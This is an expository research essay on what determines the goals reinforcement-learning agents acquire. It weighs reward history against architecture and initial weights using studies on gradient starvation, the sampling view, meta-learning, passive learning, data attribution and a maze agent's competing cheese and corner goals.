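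Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, explain that a training example contributes little to the updates once the network handles it correctly. If one feature is enough to get most examples right, little drives the network to learn the others. Under their formal definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The agent from the worked example meets this definition. Raising its colour gain from 2 to 3 changes the ratio of colour to shape from 4:1 to 9:1, so colour ends at 4.5 and shape at 0.5. The shape part halves even though the shape and the reward for approaching it stay the same.

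Their simplest experiment uses points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, which left its boundary very close to some of the points. Longer training, several standard ways of preventing overfitting and a change of architecture all failed to restore the curve. Penalising large output scores worked, because it stops a strong feature from pushing the score so high that the other features get no more training.

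These results suggest that the learning algorithm is responsible for some of what the rival explanation attributes to the architecture. The bias persisted when the architecture changed but disappeared when the training objective changed. The proof that starvation occurs also covers only very wide networks that behave almost linearly during training, with two classes and two interacting features.

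Starvation should also occur with policy gradients, though none of these experiments involved an agent. As the previous section showed, a redundant feature gains little weight once the agent approaches reliably. An agent can also starve a feature in a way a classifier can't, if it stops visiting the places where the feature would have been useful.

The order of learning matters if early features suppress later ones. The forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes how features learned early can "screen off" later ones that would do the same job. Predicting which solution a network will reach would then mean working through its training stage by stage. But the post also gives reasons why early features might not persist. For example, a more efficient circuit could form late in training and replace a collection of earlier ones. If this happens often, it should be possible to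 predict the outcome without following the order of learning.

### Does training sample from what random networks compute?

The most developed theory of this kind, the sampling view, holds that ordinary training finds functions at about the same rates as random sampling would. Random sampling here means setting all the weights at random, keeping the network only if it fits every training example, and repeating. Some of the functions a network can compute would turn up far more often than others because many more settings of the weights produce them.

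Let P(f) be the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. For any f that fits the training data,

P(f | fits the data) = P(f) / P(fits the data)

The denominator is the same for every function that fits, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Reward therefore eliminates policies that don't fit without changing the relative odds of the rest. Suppose that seeking yellow things and seeking lines both earn full reward, and that random networks compute the yellow-seeking policy four times as often as the line-seeking one. After training, the yellow-seeking policy should still turn up four times as often.

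This is close to the strongest case for architecture. The starting weights of a particular run matter less, since they are only one random draw. Different seeds could still produce different goals, but the architecture and the distribution of random weights would determine how often each goal forms.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, found early evidence for this view in a small network. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested it on a larger scale. For each experiment, they trained between ten thousand and a million copies of a network from different random weights, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, or one of its variants. They counted how often the trained copies gave each pattern of labels on a set of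 test examples. They then estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same pattern.

The two sets of frequencies matched closely for several architectures, on data that included handwritten digits and film reviews. Under random sampling, the probabilities of different functions varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and simple functions were much more likely. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias, although the training method made small, measurable differences. Their estimates for random sampling used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

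Later work has found larger differences. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew weights at random until the networks fitted the data, which is feasible only for small problems. Widening the networks improved the results of SGD but made little difference to random sampling, so the benefit of width must come from SGD. Extra depth made both worse, so they attributed that effect to the architecture. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that in matrix factorisation, a standard theoretical model, most solutions that fit the data generalise well if the network is deep enough for its width, but not if it is wide enough for its depth.

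Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, while studies that favoured the sampling view had used many more. Pakman and colleagues used a method from statistical physics to estimate the typical accuracy of randomly sampled networks that fit 30, 300 or 600 images perfectly. For their basic network on handwritten digits, random sampling gave 28.5% accuracy with 30 images, and gradient descent gave 58.7%. With 600 images the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%, so the gap shrank from 30.2 points to 13.5. The gap generally narrowed in the other cases too, though not always steadily.

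A gap of 13.5 points is still large, and the networks in this study were small, with weights that could only be +1 or −1. The sampling view therefore seems only partly right, with its accuracy depending on the network's shape and the amount of data. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, defend a weaker version. They reject the claim that training samples evenly within a region of good solutions, but find it reasonable that more training runs end up in larger regions.

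The view is also harder to apply to agents, because the cancellation above requires a fixed set of training data that every candidate function has to fit, and agents on the same schedule can have different histories. The more an agent's early behaviour affects its later experience, the less the odds among random networks can determine which goal forms.

### Can initial weights make up for architecture?

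Changing a network's architecture normally also changes its random starting weights, because the new network has different weights to set. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) separated the two using meta-learning, a form of training that searches for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. If architecture were the main source of inductive bias, networks of different designs should still perform very differently once each had good starting weights.

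They compared four designs: convolutional networks, transformers, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain stacks of fully connected layers) and LSTMs, which read input in sequence and keep a memory. They meta-trained 430 models on three kinds of task. In one, the network saw five examples of each of 20 characters from unfamiliar alphabets and then classified new examples, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. Networks with random starting weights got 200 training steps on each new task, while those with meta-learned weights got one.

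| Architecture | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy from meta-learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 28.5% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% |

With random initial weights, the convolutional network was 62 points ahead of the transformer. Meta-learning reduced this lead to 5 points, and both the transformer and the MLP then did better than a convolutional network that started from random weights. In a simpler task, learning a rule such as "red and not striped" from five examples, meta-learning raised accuracy from 63.5–73.4% to 82.3–85.8% across designs and input formats. This narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy from 9.9 to 3.5 points.

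Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture imposes weak constraints compared with what initial weights can provide, but their results include exceptions. The LSTM remained far behind on the characters. Architecture mattered most when the earlier training was a poor guide to the new task. When meta-training used only ancient alphabets, the transformer dropped to 55.4%, while the convolutional network still reached 89.8%. On arithmetic tasks far outside the range of their meta-training, however, all the designs failed badly.

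The method also changed more than the starting weights, since it learned the size and direction of each weight's update. And the experiment measured accuracy in supervised learning, so it doesn't show which of two equally rewarding goals an agent would pursue. Meta-learned weights also contain the results of thousands of training episodes, which makes them closer to the weights of a pretrained language model than to a random seed. Attributing a goal to initialisation in such cases still leaves the question of how the earlier training shaped those weights.

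### Different mechanisms for the same sums

Even with random starting weights, networks can learn the same task in different ways. Lawrence Chan explained his doubts about theses 6 and 7 using the example of modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. Networks often solve it by placing the numbers around circles and combining their positions. Each circle has a frequency, which determines how many times the numbers wrap around it.

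Chan reported that a one-layer transformer learned to add with three to five main frequencies, while a two-layer MLP with a comparable number of weights used up to 50. Four transformers with the same settings and training data but different seeds also learned different frequencies. Three of them used four main frequencies and one used three. Every update used the whole dataset, so these differences must have come from the initial weights rather than the order of the examples.

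He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, have since worked out how initial weights can have this effect. In the two-layer networks they studied, each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. They proved that one frequency comes to dominate the neuron during training because it grows exponentially faster than the others, and that this is the frequency that starts out largest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights. This is a more elaborate version of the earlier example, in which 0.04 and 0.01 grew to 4 and 1. But in their main experiment, chance decided only which frequency each neuron learned, and the 512 neurons together still covered all 11 possible frequencies.

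Architecture can affect the procedure a network learns as well as the frequencies it uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers with either adjustable or fixed attention, the mechanism that lets one part of the input influence how the network processes another. The standard network, with adjustable attention, added the angles of the two numbers, as on a clock face. The network with fixed attention averaged the numbers' positions on the circle and worked out which "pizza slice" contained the midpoint. Adding angles requires multiplication, which adjustable attention makes easy, whereas the pizza method needs only absolute values.

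McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these differences are superficial. They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers and found that all of them used the same general method. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of nearby candidates on its own circle, and combining several frequencies leaves one answer. They also found that an MLP with one hidden layer uses every available frequency, but uses far fewer if it has another layer or can learn its own representation of the input numbers. So the contrast Chan drew between a transformer and an MLP may partly come from these design details.

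Whether training gave the same result in all these networks therefore depends on the level of detail at which one compares them. For goals, the relevant level is what an agent does in new situations. Modular addition can't test that, because two networks that have fully learned the task give the same answer to every possible sum, however different their frequencies. In contrast, an agent that seeks yellow and one that seeks lines behave differently when they have to choose between a yellow gem and a red line.

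## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

As the worked example showed, an agent's choice between a yellow gem and a red line reveals what it prefers, but not why. To find the cause, researchers have to change one part of training at a time, such as the rewards, the architecture or the starting weights, and see whether the preference changes. Isolating one factor is harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, because changing the starting weights usually also changes which rewards the agent receives.

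### High and low path dependence

Shard theorists expect value formation to be path dependent. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, by Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger, breaks that idea into properties that researchers can measure. If path dependence is high, the circuits that a network learns early differ from run to run, survive to the end of training, and largely determine what the finished network does in new situations. If it is low, different runs produce nearly the same network, and circuits that form late often replace the early ones. Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about which is closer to the truth.

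The simplest property on their list is variance across runs. One could train 30 agents on yellow lines alone, changing only the seed, and count how many then choose the gem. If the agents differ, they might fall into clusters, with half always choosing the gem and half always the line, for example, or each might choose the gem some intermediate share of the time. Clusters can also be stable, meaning that further training undoes a small change to the weights, but a large change moves the network permanently into another cluster.

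Testing other properties requires copies of the network saved during training. A circuit survives if the finished network still uses it for the same job. A mid-training model has predictive power if it can be used halfway through a run to predict how the agent will turn out. Hebbar and Hubinger give the example of an agent that ends up with the wrong proxy in half of all runs, and ask whether examining the agent early in a run would show which proxy it will end up with.

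They suspect that these properties go together, but say they have no proof. The properties could also occur separately. For example, every agent might learn the same circuits early and keep them. This would help a designer, because the halfway copy would predict the finished agent perfectly and the seed would make no difference.

Whether training counts as path-dependent can depend on what varies between runs, as a disagreement in the comments on Hebbar and Hubinger's post shows. One commenter expected basically no path dependence in most current architectures. Another described a small classifier that trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on its weights and then continued without one. For at least 5,000 more steps, its decision boundary stayed different from that of a network that never had the penalty. This commenter argued that nearly all random starting weights might lead to one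 result while a simple, deliberate change early in training leads to another. The reply was that both sides agreed on this, but that such a case shouldn't count as path dependence because the path makes no difference in ordinary runs.

Under Hebbar and Hubinger's definition, sensitivity to early reward and sensitivity to the seed both count as path dependence, but only the first supports shard theory. Brown and Young test for sensitivity to early reward in mazes by comparing agents that learn to seek red crosses and then blue rings with agents that learn these in the reverse order. If the two groups end up with different preferences, a designer could influence an agent's preferences by choosing the order.

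### A crossed experiment

A researcher could compare the influences directly by training 270 agents, one for each combination of 3 reward schedules, 3 architectures and 30 seeds. All three schedules reward approaching yellow lines. The first also rewards approaching lines of other colours (but never red), the second also rewards approaching yellow objects of other shapes (but never gems), and the third rewards nothing else. After training, the researcher would test each agent in 100 mazes that each contain a yellow gem and a red line, and count how often it reaches the gem first.

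The table gives the average percentage for each group of 30 agents. All the numbers are invented.

| Schedule | Small convolutional network | Deep convolutional network | Transformer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow lines and other lines | 32 | 26 | 38 | 32 |
| Yellow lines only | 32 | 62 | 56 | 50 |
| Yellow lines and other yellow objects | 50 | 62 | 92 | 68 |
| Average | 38 | 50 | 62 | 50 |

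The researcher can divide up the differences between agents using variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The schedule averages are 18 points below the overall average, equal to it, and 18 points above it, so the schedule contributes (18² + 0² + 18²) / 3 = 216 to the variance. The architecture averages are 12 points below, equal and 12 points above, which contributes 96. If these two effects added together, transformers that also got reward for other yellow objects would choose the gem 50 + 18 + 12 = 80% of the time, but they choose it 92% of the time. Such departures from addition are called the interaction, and across the nine groups they contribute 72. Suppose the seed makes agents within each group vary around their average with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, which contributes another 96. The total is 480, of which the schedule accounts for 45%, architecture 20%, the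 interaction 15% and the seed 20%.

On the strong reading of theses 6 and 7, the schedule should account for close to 100% of the variation. If the architecture determines the goal, the columns should differ greatly and the rows very little. If random starting weights determine it, most of the variation should be among agents with the same schedule and architecture. On the sampling view, the pattern should be more mixed. Seeds should matter a lot when the agent trains only on yellow lines, since both goals then earn full reward, and the architecture should determine what share of seeds leads to each goal.

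In the invented result, the effect of the reward schedule depends on the architecture. Adding reward for other yellow objects raises the preference for gems by 18 points in the small convolutional network and 36 points in the transformer, but has no effect in the deep convolutional network. Neither the schedule nor the architecture alone would have been enough to predict this pattern. A sizeable interaction like this therefore contradicts both pure accounts, even though the schedule has the largest share, which by itself would seem to favour reward modestly.

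A designer who has already chosen an architecture can still test schedules on it. Among agents with the same architecture, the schedule accounts for 75% of the variance, averaged over the three architectures. The figure is 84% for the transformer and only 43% for the small convolutional network. So a weaker version of thesis 7 could hold for some networks even if the claim that values are relatively independent of architecture is false.

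The number of seeds matters too. With 30 agents in a group, chance moves the group's average by about 1.8 points, so it couldn't plausibly explain a 36-point difference. With only one agent for each combination, the researcher couldn't distinguish an interaction from luck. Averages can also hide clusters of agents that behave very differently, which matters to a designer. An average of 50% could come from 30 agents that each choose the gem about half the time, or from 15 that always choose it and 15 that never do.

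Each factor's share of the variance also depends on how widely the researcher varied that factor. If the extra objects appeared less often, so that every effect of the schedule was half as large, the schedule's share would fall from 45% to about 20% and the architecture's would rise from 20% to about 36%, even though the networks would learn in the same way as before. A study will therefore tend to favour shard theory if it compares three very different schedules on three similar convolutional networks, and the rival explanation if it compares small changes in reward across very different networks. Estimates of the heritability of human traits have the same limitation. The preferences in each group are more informative than the percentages of variance.

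### What does a difference between seeds mean?

The 20% above combines the effects of initial weights and training episodes, but researchers can separate them by giving each its own seed. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) does something similar for language models, comparing runs that differ only in their initial weights with runs that differ only in the order of the data. In those runs, data order had somewhat more effect than initial weights on which kinds of text contributed most at each stage.

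In reinforcement learning, using separate seeds isn't enough to tell the explanations apart, because initial weights also affect the reward history. If two agents start with different weights and end up with different goals, the weights may have made one feature more salient, or they may have led one agent to a place where it happened to find yellow gems, and the reward then shaped its goal. A shard theorist and a critic could both cite the result as support for their view.

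In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) call this sort of growing divergence a cascading effect. They trained agents to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. When they fixed every source of randomness, five runs gave identical scores. They then let one source vary at a time, with five runs for each. When only the initial weights varied, the standard deviation of the final score was 43.6% of the average. It was 16.9% when only the exploratory moves varied, and 12.4% when the only variation came from tiny rounding differences in the graphics processor.

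These results can't establish that initial weights are very powerful, though they might suggest it. With so few runs, Nagarajan and colleagues found no significant difference between the effect of initial weights and the effect of exploration. And if rounding errors can change a score by so much, training amplifies almost any disturbance. Changing the initial weights might therefore change the outcome even if no particular weights reliably lead to a particular outcome.

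In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) tested whether an agent's starting point reliably affects its score. They trained agents to control simulated bodies from camera images, using pairs of runs with the same initial weights and the same first experience but letting all other randomness vary. If some starting points were better than others, the two runs in a pair should have had similar scores. The correlation between them was close to zero, so the starting point had little lasting influence on the score.

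Neither study measured goals, and two agents can earn the same score while pursuing different things. But the same design would work for goals. A researcher could take 30 sets of initial weights, train several agents from each on different mazes, and then have every agent choose between the gem and the line. If agents with the same initial weights make the same choice whichever mazes they trained in, that counts against explanations that rely on the rewards in particular episodes. If they agree no more often than agents with different initial weights, that counts against explanations that rely on initial weights. Agreement would still be ambiguous, because weights that reliably send an agent to the left may also reliably give it the same rewards.

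### Training on another agent's experience

One way to remove that ambiguity is to give networks with different initial weights the same history. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this tandem learning. An active agent plays and learns as usual. A passive agent with different initial weights never acts during training, but learns from the same batches of the active agent's experience in the same order. The passive agent's weights therefore can't affect which situations and rewards it learns from.

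If passive agents with many different initial weights all acquired the active agent's preference for yellow, that would be strong evidence that initial weights can determine the goal only by changing what an agent experiences. If half of them preferred yellow and half preferred lines, reward history couldn't explain the difference, because it was the same for all of them. Giving the passive agents another architecture would test the effect of architecture in the same way.

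However, passive agents often learn badly. Ostrovski and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games, using agents that estimate how much reward each action will bring. After 100 million steps, the active and passive agents disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of situations on average. In a "forked" version, the passive agent starts as an exact copy of a trained active agent. The active agent then stops learning but keeps playing, and the copy learns from that play. In all but the easiest games, the copy quickly got worse. The main cause seems to be that the passive agent misjudges actions that are rare in the recorded experience and can't correct the mistake by trying them.

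So a passive agent that ignores the yellow gem may simply be incompetent. Passive agents learn better when the active agent takes more random actions, because the recording then covers more possibilities. Replacing 10–20% of the recorded experience with the passive agent's own also helps a lot, and replacing half eliminated the gap between passive and active agents, but the agent's weights can then influence its history again. It would be better to compare passive agents with each other. One could record three active agents, train 30 new networks on each recording, and test the ones that can find their way around. Since all of them learned passively, any systematic difference between networks trained on different recordings would come from the history, and differences among networks trained on the same recording would come from their initial weights.

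An agent may also learn more from recorded experience than the designer intends. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, studied language models that pick up another model's preferences from apparently unrelated data. They trained a teacher model to favour a particular animal, had it produce sequences of numbers, and trained student models on those numbers. Some students came to favour the animal more than any student in a control group did. Among these students, in one family of small models, the probability assigned to the animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points when student and teacher began as the same model. The median rise was 6.0 points when they shared only their initial weights, 1.9 when they shared only the order of their earlier training data, and 0.8 when they shared neither.

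In a second model family, sharing initial weights gave no such advantage over sharing the training data, and none of these models was learning from reward. The experiment still raises the possibility that a passive agent with the same initial weights as the active one could copy the active agent's preference through details of the recorded actions, and that researchers could mistake this for an effect of the rewards.

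### Removing reinforcement events

Researchers can also keep the network the same and change its reward history. They can delete chosen reinforcement events, repeat the training and see whether the goal still forms. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) did this in *D'BEAST* with an agent that learned to drive in a simulator. They recorded every update and marked those that involved a bad experience, such as a collision or leaving the road. They then repeated the last stage of training in two altered versions, one without the bad experiences and one that kept them but removed their penalties.

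The original agent reached its destination from 33 of 40 starting positions, while neither altered agent reached it from any. The effect of reward was clearer in an earlier stage, in which a pedestrian might cross the road. There the original agent succeeded 34 times, the agent without the bad experiences 32 times, and the agent that had the experiences without the penalties only 10 times. An agent therefore did worse with unpenalised bad experiences than with none, which suggests that the penalties deterred the original agent.

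Irfan and colleagues also examined 47 individual decisions that the original agent made differently from an altered agent that was about to fail. In 46 cases, removing a small group of bad experiences, or only their penalties, made the original agent choose the failing agent's action. At least half the time, one experience was enough. In one case the agent braked and steered left because, in training episode 435, accelerating straight ahead in the same situation had taken it off the road. Removing the same number of other bad experiences, chosen at random, never changed a decision.

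This is about as clear as tracing behaviour to reward can get, but the agent's design made it easy. The agent had no neural network and stored a separate value for each action in each situation, so an update about one situation couldn't directly alter the value of another. Its designers also decided which situations counted as the same, by describing each one with seven features such as speed and distance to the nearest object. In a neural network, architecture and initial weights help determine which situations are treated as the same.

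Repeating a fixed record also leaves out the effect of each event on later experience. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes replay, which keeps all later data as they were, from letting the altered agent collect new data. Suppose an early reward for reaching a yellow line kept an agent near its starting point, so it never found rewarded yellow gems further away. Replaying the record without that event would slightly weaken the agent's attraction to yellow. But an agent that continued without the event might wander further, find the gems and end up more attracted to yellow. Rege proves that the two methods can give answers with opposite signs even in a two-step learning problem, and that in general no amount of replay can show what new data the agent would have collected. The difference is small if the learning rate is low and the agent keeps trying all its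 actions.

Replay is therefore enough to trace one finished agent's goals to its reward history, but a designer considering changing the schedule needs to know what would happen if training really continued without the event.

Retraining a large network to measure each event's effect would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the effects instead, which is called data attribution. Hu, Wu and colleagues developed a version for reinforcement learning in *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), which traces an agent's behaviour to recent training records. They acknowledge that its scores can't be clearly interpreted as the effect of removing a record, mainly because the agent and its data keep changing each other.

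Such scores can also reflect how large a training update was rather than how it affected the behaviour. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used reinforcement learning to plant a behaviour with a known cause in a language model, then tested whether attribution methods could find the training steps responsible. Ranking steps by the size of their update, without considering the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. On two of three seeds, it matched or beat the best method that did consider the behaviour. Evidence that a goal came from particular rewards therefore needs to come from a method that beats this ranking.

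If deleting the rewards for approaching yellow things left a competent agent just as attracted to yellow, that would count against shard theory. If deleting a few of those rewards removed the attraction, and deleting the same number of other rewards did not, that would count against the claim that the attraction depends little on reward. But researchers can learn little about selection from deletion when two features always appear together. In the worked example with the higher colour gain, removing any of the rewards would leave the ratio of colour to shape at 4 to 1. To test selection, researchers have to add events in which one feature appears without the other, such as a rewarded approach to a blue line.

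### Checking an untrained network

Researchers can also look inside an agent. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Turner's team reported that some channels in their network track the location of the goal. (A channel is the map that one filter produces as it passes over the image.) This tracking doesn't show that reward produced the channels, because a convolutional network may respond to a visible object before any training.

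Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, found this in photographs. They added up the activity of all the channels at each position and treated the positions with above-average activity as the object. An attempt succeeded if the resulting box matched the true one closely enough. A standard convolutional network trained to classify images succeeded 51.9% of the time, and one with random weights succeeded 48.2% of the time. Guessing the whole image would have succeeded 38.8% of the time. Cao and Wu suspect that plain backgrounds tend to leave the network's units inactive, so more textured regions stand out. The bias depends on the architecture. A vision transformer, which lacks these convolutional layers, succeeded 50.9% of the time after training but only 40.5% with random weights.

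A channel in an untrained network could track the goal simply because the goal is a brightly coloured object in a maze of plain corridors. Anyone who finds a goal-tracking channel in a trained network should therefore repeat the measurement on the network's initial weights. The search has to be equally thorough in both, because the best of a hundred random channels may track the goal well by luck. If the untrained channels track the goal as well as the trained ones, the tracking isn't evidence for shard theory, although reward might still have built the connection from those channels to movement that makes the circuit goal-like. If tracking is absent at first and appears as rewards accumulate, the architecture alone can't explain it.

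The same check matters for other interpretability methods. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating a network's activity into features. A language model described each feature, and a score measured how well the description picked out the text that activated it. Features from transformers with random weights often scored about as well as features from trained ones. However, features became less tied to single words in the later layers of the trained models, which did not happen in the random models.

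Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) give a good example of stronger internal evidence in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Simple decoders could read the agent's planned moves far better from its internal activity than from the board, so the plans were more than a copy of the input. The researchers then altered the plans to make the agent take an unnecessarily long route. In the network's last layer this worked 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. Among copies of the agent saved early in training, those with more readable plans also improved more when given extra computation.

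Together these results make it very likely that the agent learned to form plans during training and that it uses them. They don't test what determines which shards form, because every level rewarded the same thing and all the main experiments used one architecture. Bush and colleagues leave the role of architecture in the emergence of planning to future work.

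## Do the circuits found in trained agents match their reward history?

Unlike the Sokoban agent, some trained agents have competing goals. The best-known example is a maze-solving network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained for research on goal misgeneralisation. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Turner's team later looked for shards in this network. Because the training rule was simple, what they found inside the network can be compared with what earned reward.

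### A mouse with two goals

The agent is a mouse in a maze that contains a piece of cheese. It starts in the bottom-left corner, sees the whole maze as a small colour image and has no memory. Its network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. After 200 million steps in 100,000 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese in nearly every episode.

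When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it, sometimes headed for the top-right corner, and occasionally did neither. The team concentrated on mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese leaves the path to the corner. In about 5,000 such mazes, the mouse got the cheese 71.4% of the time, so anyone who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model did better, at 82.4%, using three distances:

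- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each of the three distances grew. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Removing it from the model lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner in one maze, but ignored cheese only two squares off its path in another, where the cheese was further from the corner.

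The choice between cheese and corner is therefore not random, though the model still gets more than one maze in six wrong. The corner goal is also hard to define, because in some mazes the mouse settles well short of the corner. The team at first dismissed these cases as exceptions, but in the forum version of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* they concluded that the mouse's goals were richer than a combination of "get the cheese" and "go to the top right".

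### Circuits that track the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze. The team looked at these maps while moving the cheese and found 11 channels that responded to it wherever it was. To test whether the mouse used these channels, they replaced the values in them with values from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the other maze had the cheese elsewhere, and 11% of the time when it had the cheese in the same place, so the channels must also carry some other information.

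The team also compared these channels with 11 others chosen at random, this time measuring the average change in the mouse's move probabilities over whole mazes. For the cheese channels, the change was 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26% when it might be anywhere. For the random channels, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. The cheese's location made a difference only for the cheese channels, but Turner thought the difference was a bit smaller than it should have been if the hypothesis were right.

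The team also steered the mouse by setting one of the layer's 32,768 values, in cheese channel 55, to a high positive number. The mouse then often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Changing one value in each of the 11 cheese channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team didn't find.

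They could also weaken one goal without weakening the other. They recorded how the presence of cheese changed the network's activity at the start of a maze. Subtracting that change throughout the maze made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, while adding it had no effect. A similar adjustment for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there, and both adjustments worked when applied together. This supports Turner's claim that researchers can influence the parts of an agent's goals separately.

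One reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only hold information about where the cheese is. Turner replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever part of the network draws the mouse to a target that follows the cheese, so moving the target changes the motivation. That definition seems reasonable, but it covers both tracking the cheese and using its location to guide movement. As the previous section explained, reward may have produced only the connection between the two.

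### Does reward explain the balance between cheese and corner?

The existence and content readings of reward traceability both fit this network. It would not navigate mazes without training, and both the cheese and the top-right region coincided with reward in every successful episode. It is harder to tell whether the selection reading fits.

Training did favour the cheese over the corner itself. As Turner pointed out in a comment, a mouse that went to the corner would often have missed the cheese, which could be anywhere in the five-by-five block. But a two-stage mouse, which heads for the top right and then goes to the cheese once it is nearby, would have done about as well as a pure cheese-seeker. Peli Grietzer, who did the team's statistics, noted that in training mazes the paths to the cheese and to the corner almost always split inside the block. Until the paths split, the two mice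 make the same moves and earn the same reward. The trained mouse behaves more like the two-stage one, and its reward history doesn't explain why.

A different reward history did produce a different balance. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks of the same design, each with the cheese placed somewhere in a top-right block, which ranged from a single square to 15 by 15. The networks with the two smallest blocks never pursued cheese outside the top-right five-by-five area. A reader predicted that the 15-by-15 network would get the cheese more than 95% of the time. Turner, who had the original results, called this a "nice prediction", though he had found a few episodes in which this network ignored the cheese. With the architecture fixed, changing the reward schedule moved the agents from ignoring distant cheese to almost always seeking it. This is good evidence for a modest version of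 thesis 7, although there was only one network for each block size.

The team also fitted their three-distance model to 13 of these networks, using about 550 mazes for each. A negative coefficient in the table means the mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as that distance grew.

| Distance | Range across 13 networks | Five-by-five network |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | −2.29 to −1.21 | −1.28 |
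| Decision square to cheese, steps | −1.61 to −0.28 | −0.35 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.75 to +0.15 | −0.75 |

The signs of the first two coefficients were the same in every network. The third was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one, and it was strongest in the network the team had chosen to study in detail.

The first coefficient didn't shrink as the block grew. It was −1.28 for the five-by-five block and −1.73 for the largest. If reward history determined how much the corner matters, one might expect it to shrink, because the mouse would have earned rewards further from the corner. But this is a poor test, because a mouse that always gets cheese inside its training block and often misses it outside will show a strong effect of distance from the corner wherever the edge of the block is. Measuring how far from the corner the cheese has to be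 before each mouse starts to ignore it would be more informative.

Peli Grietzer suggested how reward history could explain the effects of distance. In training, whenever the mouse turned off towards the cheese and got a reward, the cheese was close to both the mouse and the corner. The mouse may therefore pursue cheese more strongly the more a new situation resembles those occasions. This explanation fits shard theory, but it predicts too much. The mouse was also close to the corner on those occasions, so a shorter distance between the decision square and the corner should have made cheese-seeking more likely too. The team expected this, but the first analysis found the opposite. They later decided that the opposite effect was a statistical artefact, and this distance alone predicted the mouse's choices no better than always guessing "cheese". Reward history suggests several kinds of similarity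 that the network could have used, but we can't tell from it which of them the network will use.

### Why would straight-line distance matter?

An agent that aims only to get its reward soon should consider the number of steps to the cheese and ignore the straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls. The team therefore thought it significant that straight-line distance seemed to affect the agent's behaviour even after they controlled for the number of steps. Turner said shard theory had led them to expect this, and that testing it was the only behavioural experiment he had proposed before the project began.

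The evidence is weak, however. The two distances are highly correlated (0.89), so their effects are hard to separate. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance from the model did not reduce its accuracy. When the team edited mazes by hand, adding steps while keeping the straight-line distances fixed reliably made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese. Edits that changed the straight-line distance gave mixed results. Turner later said he wished he hadn't made it a headline finding.

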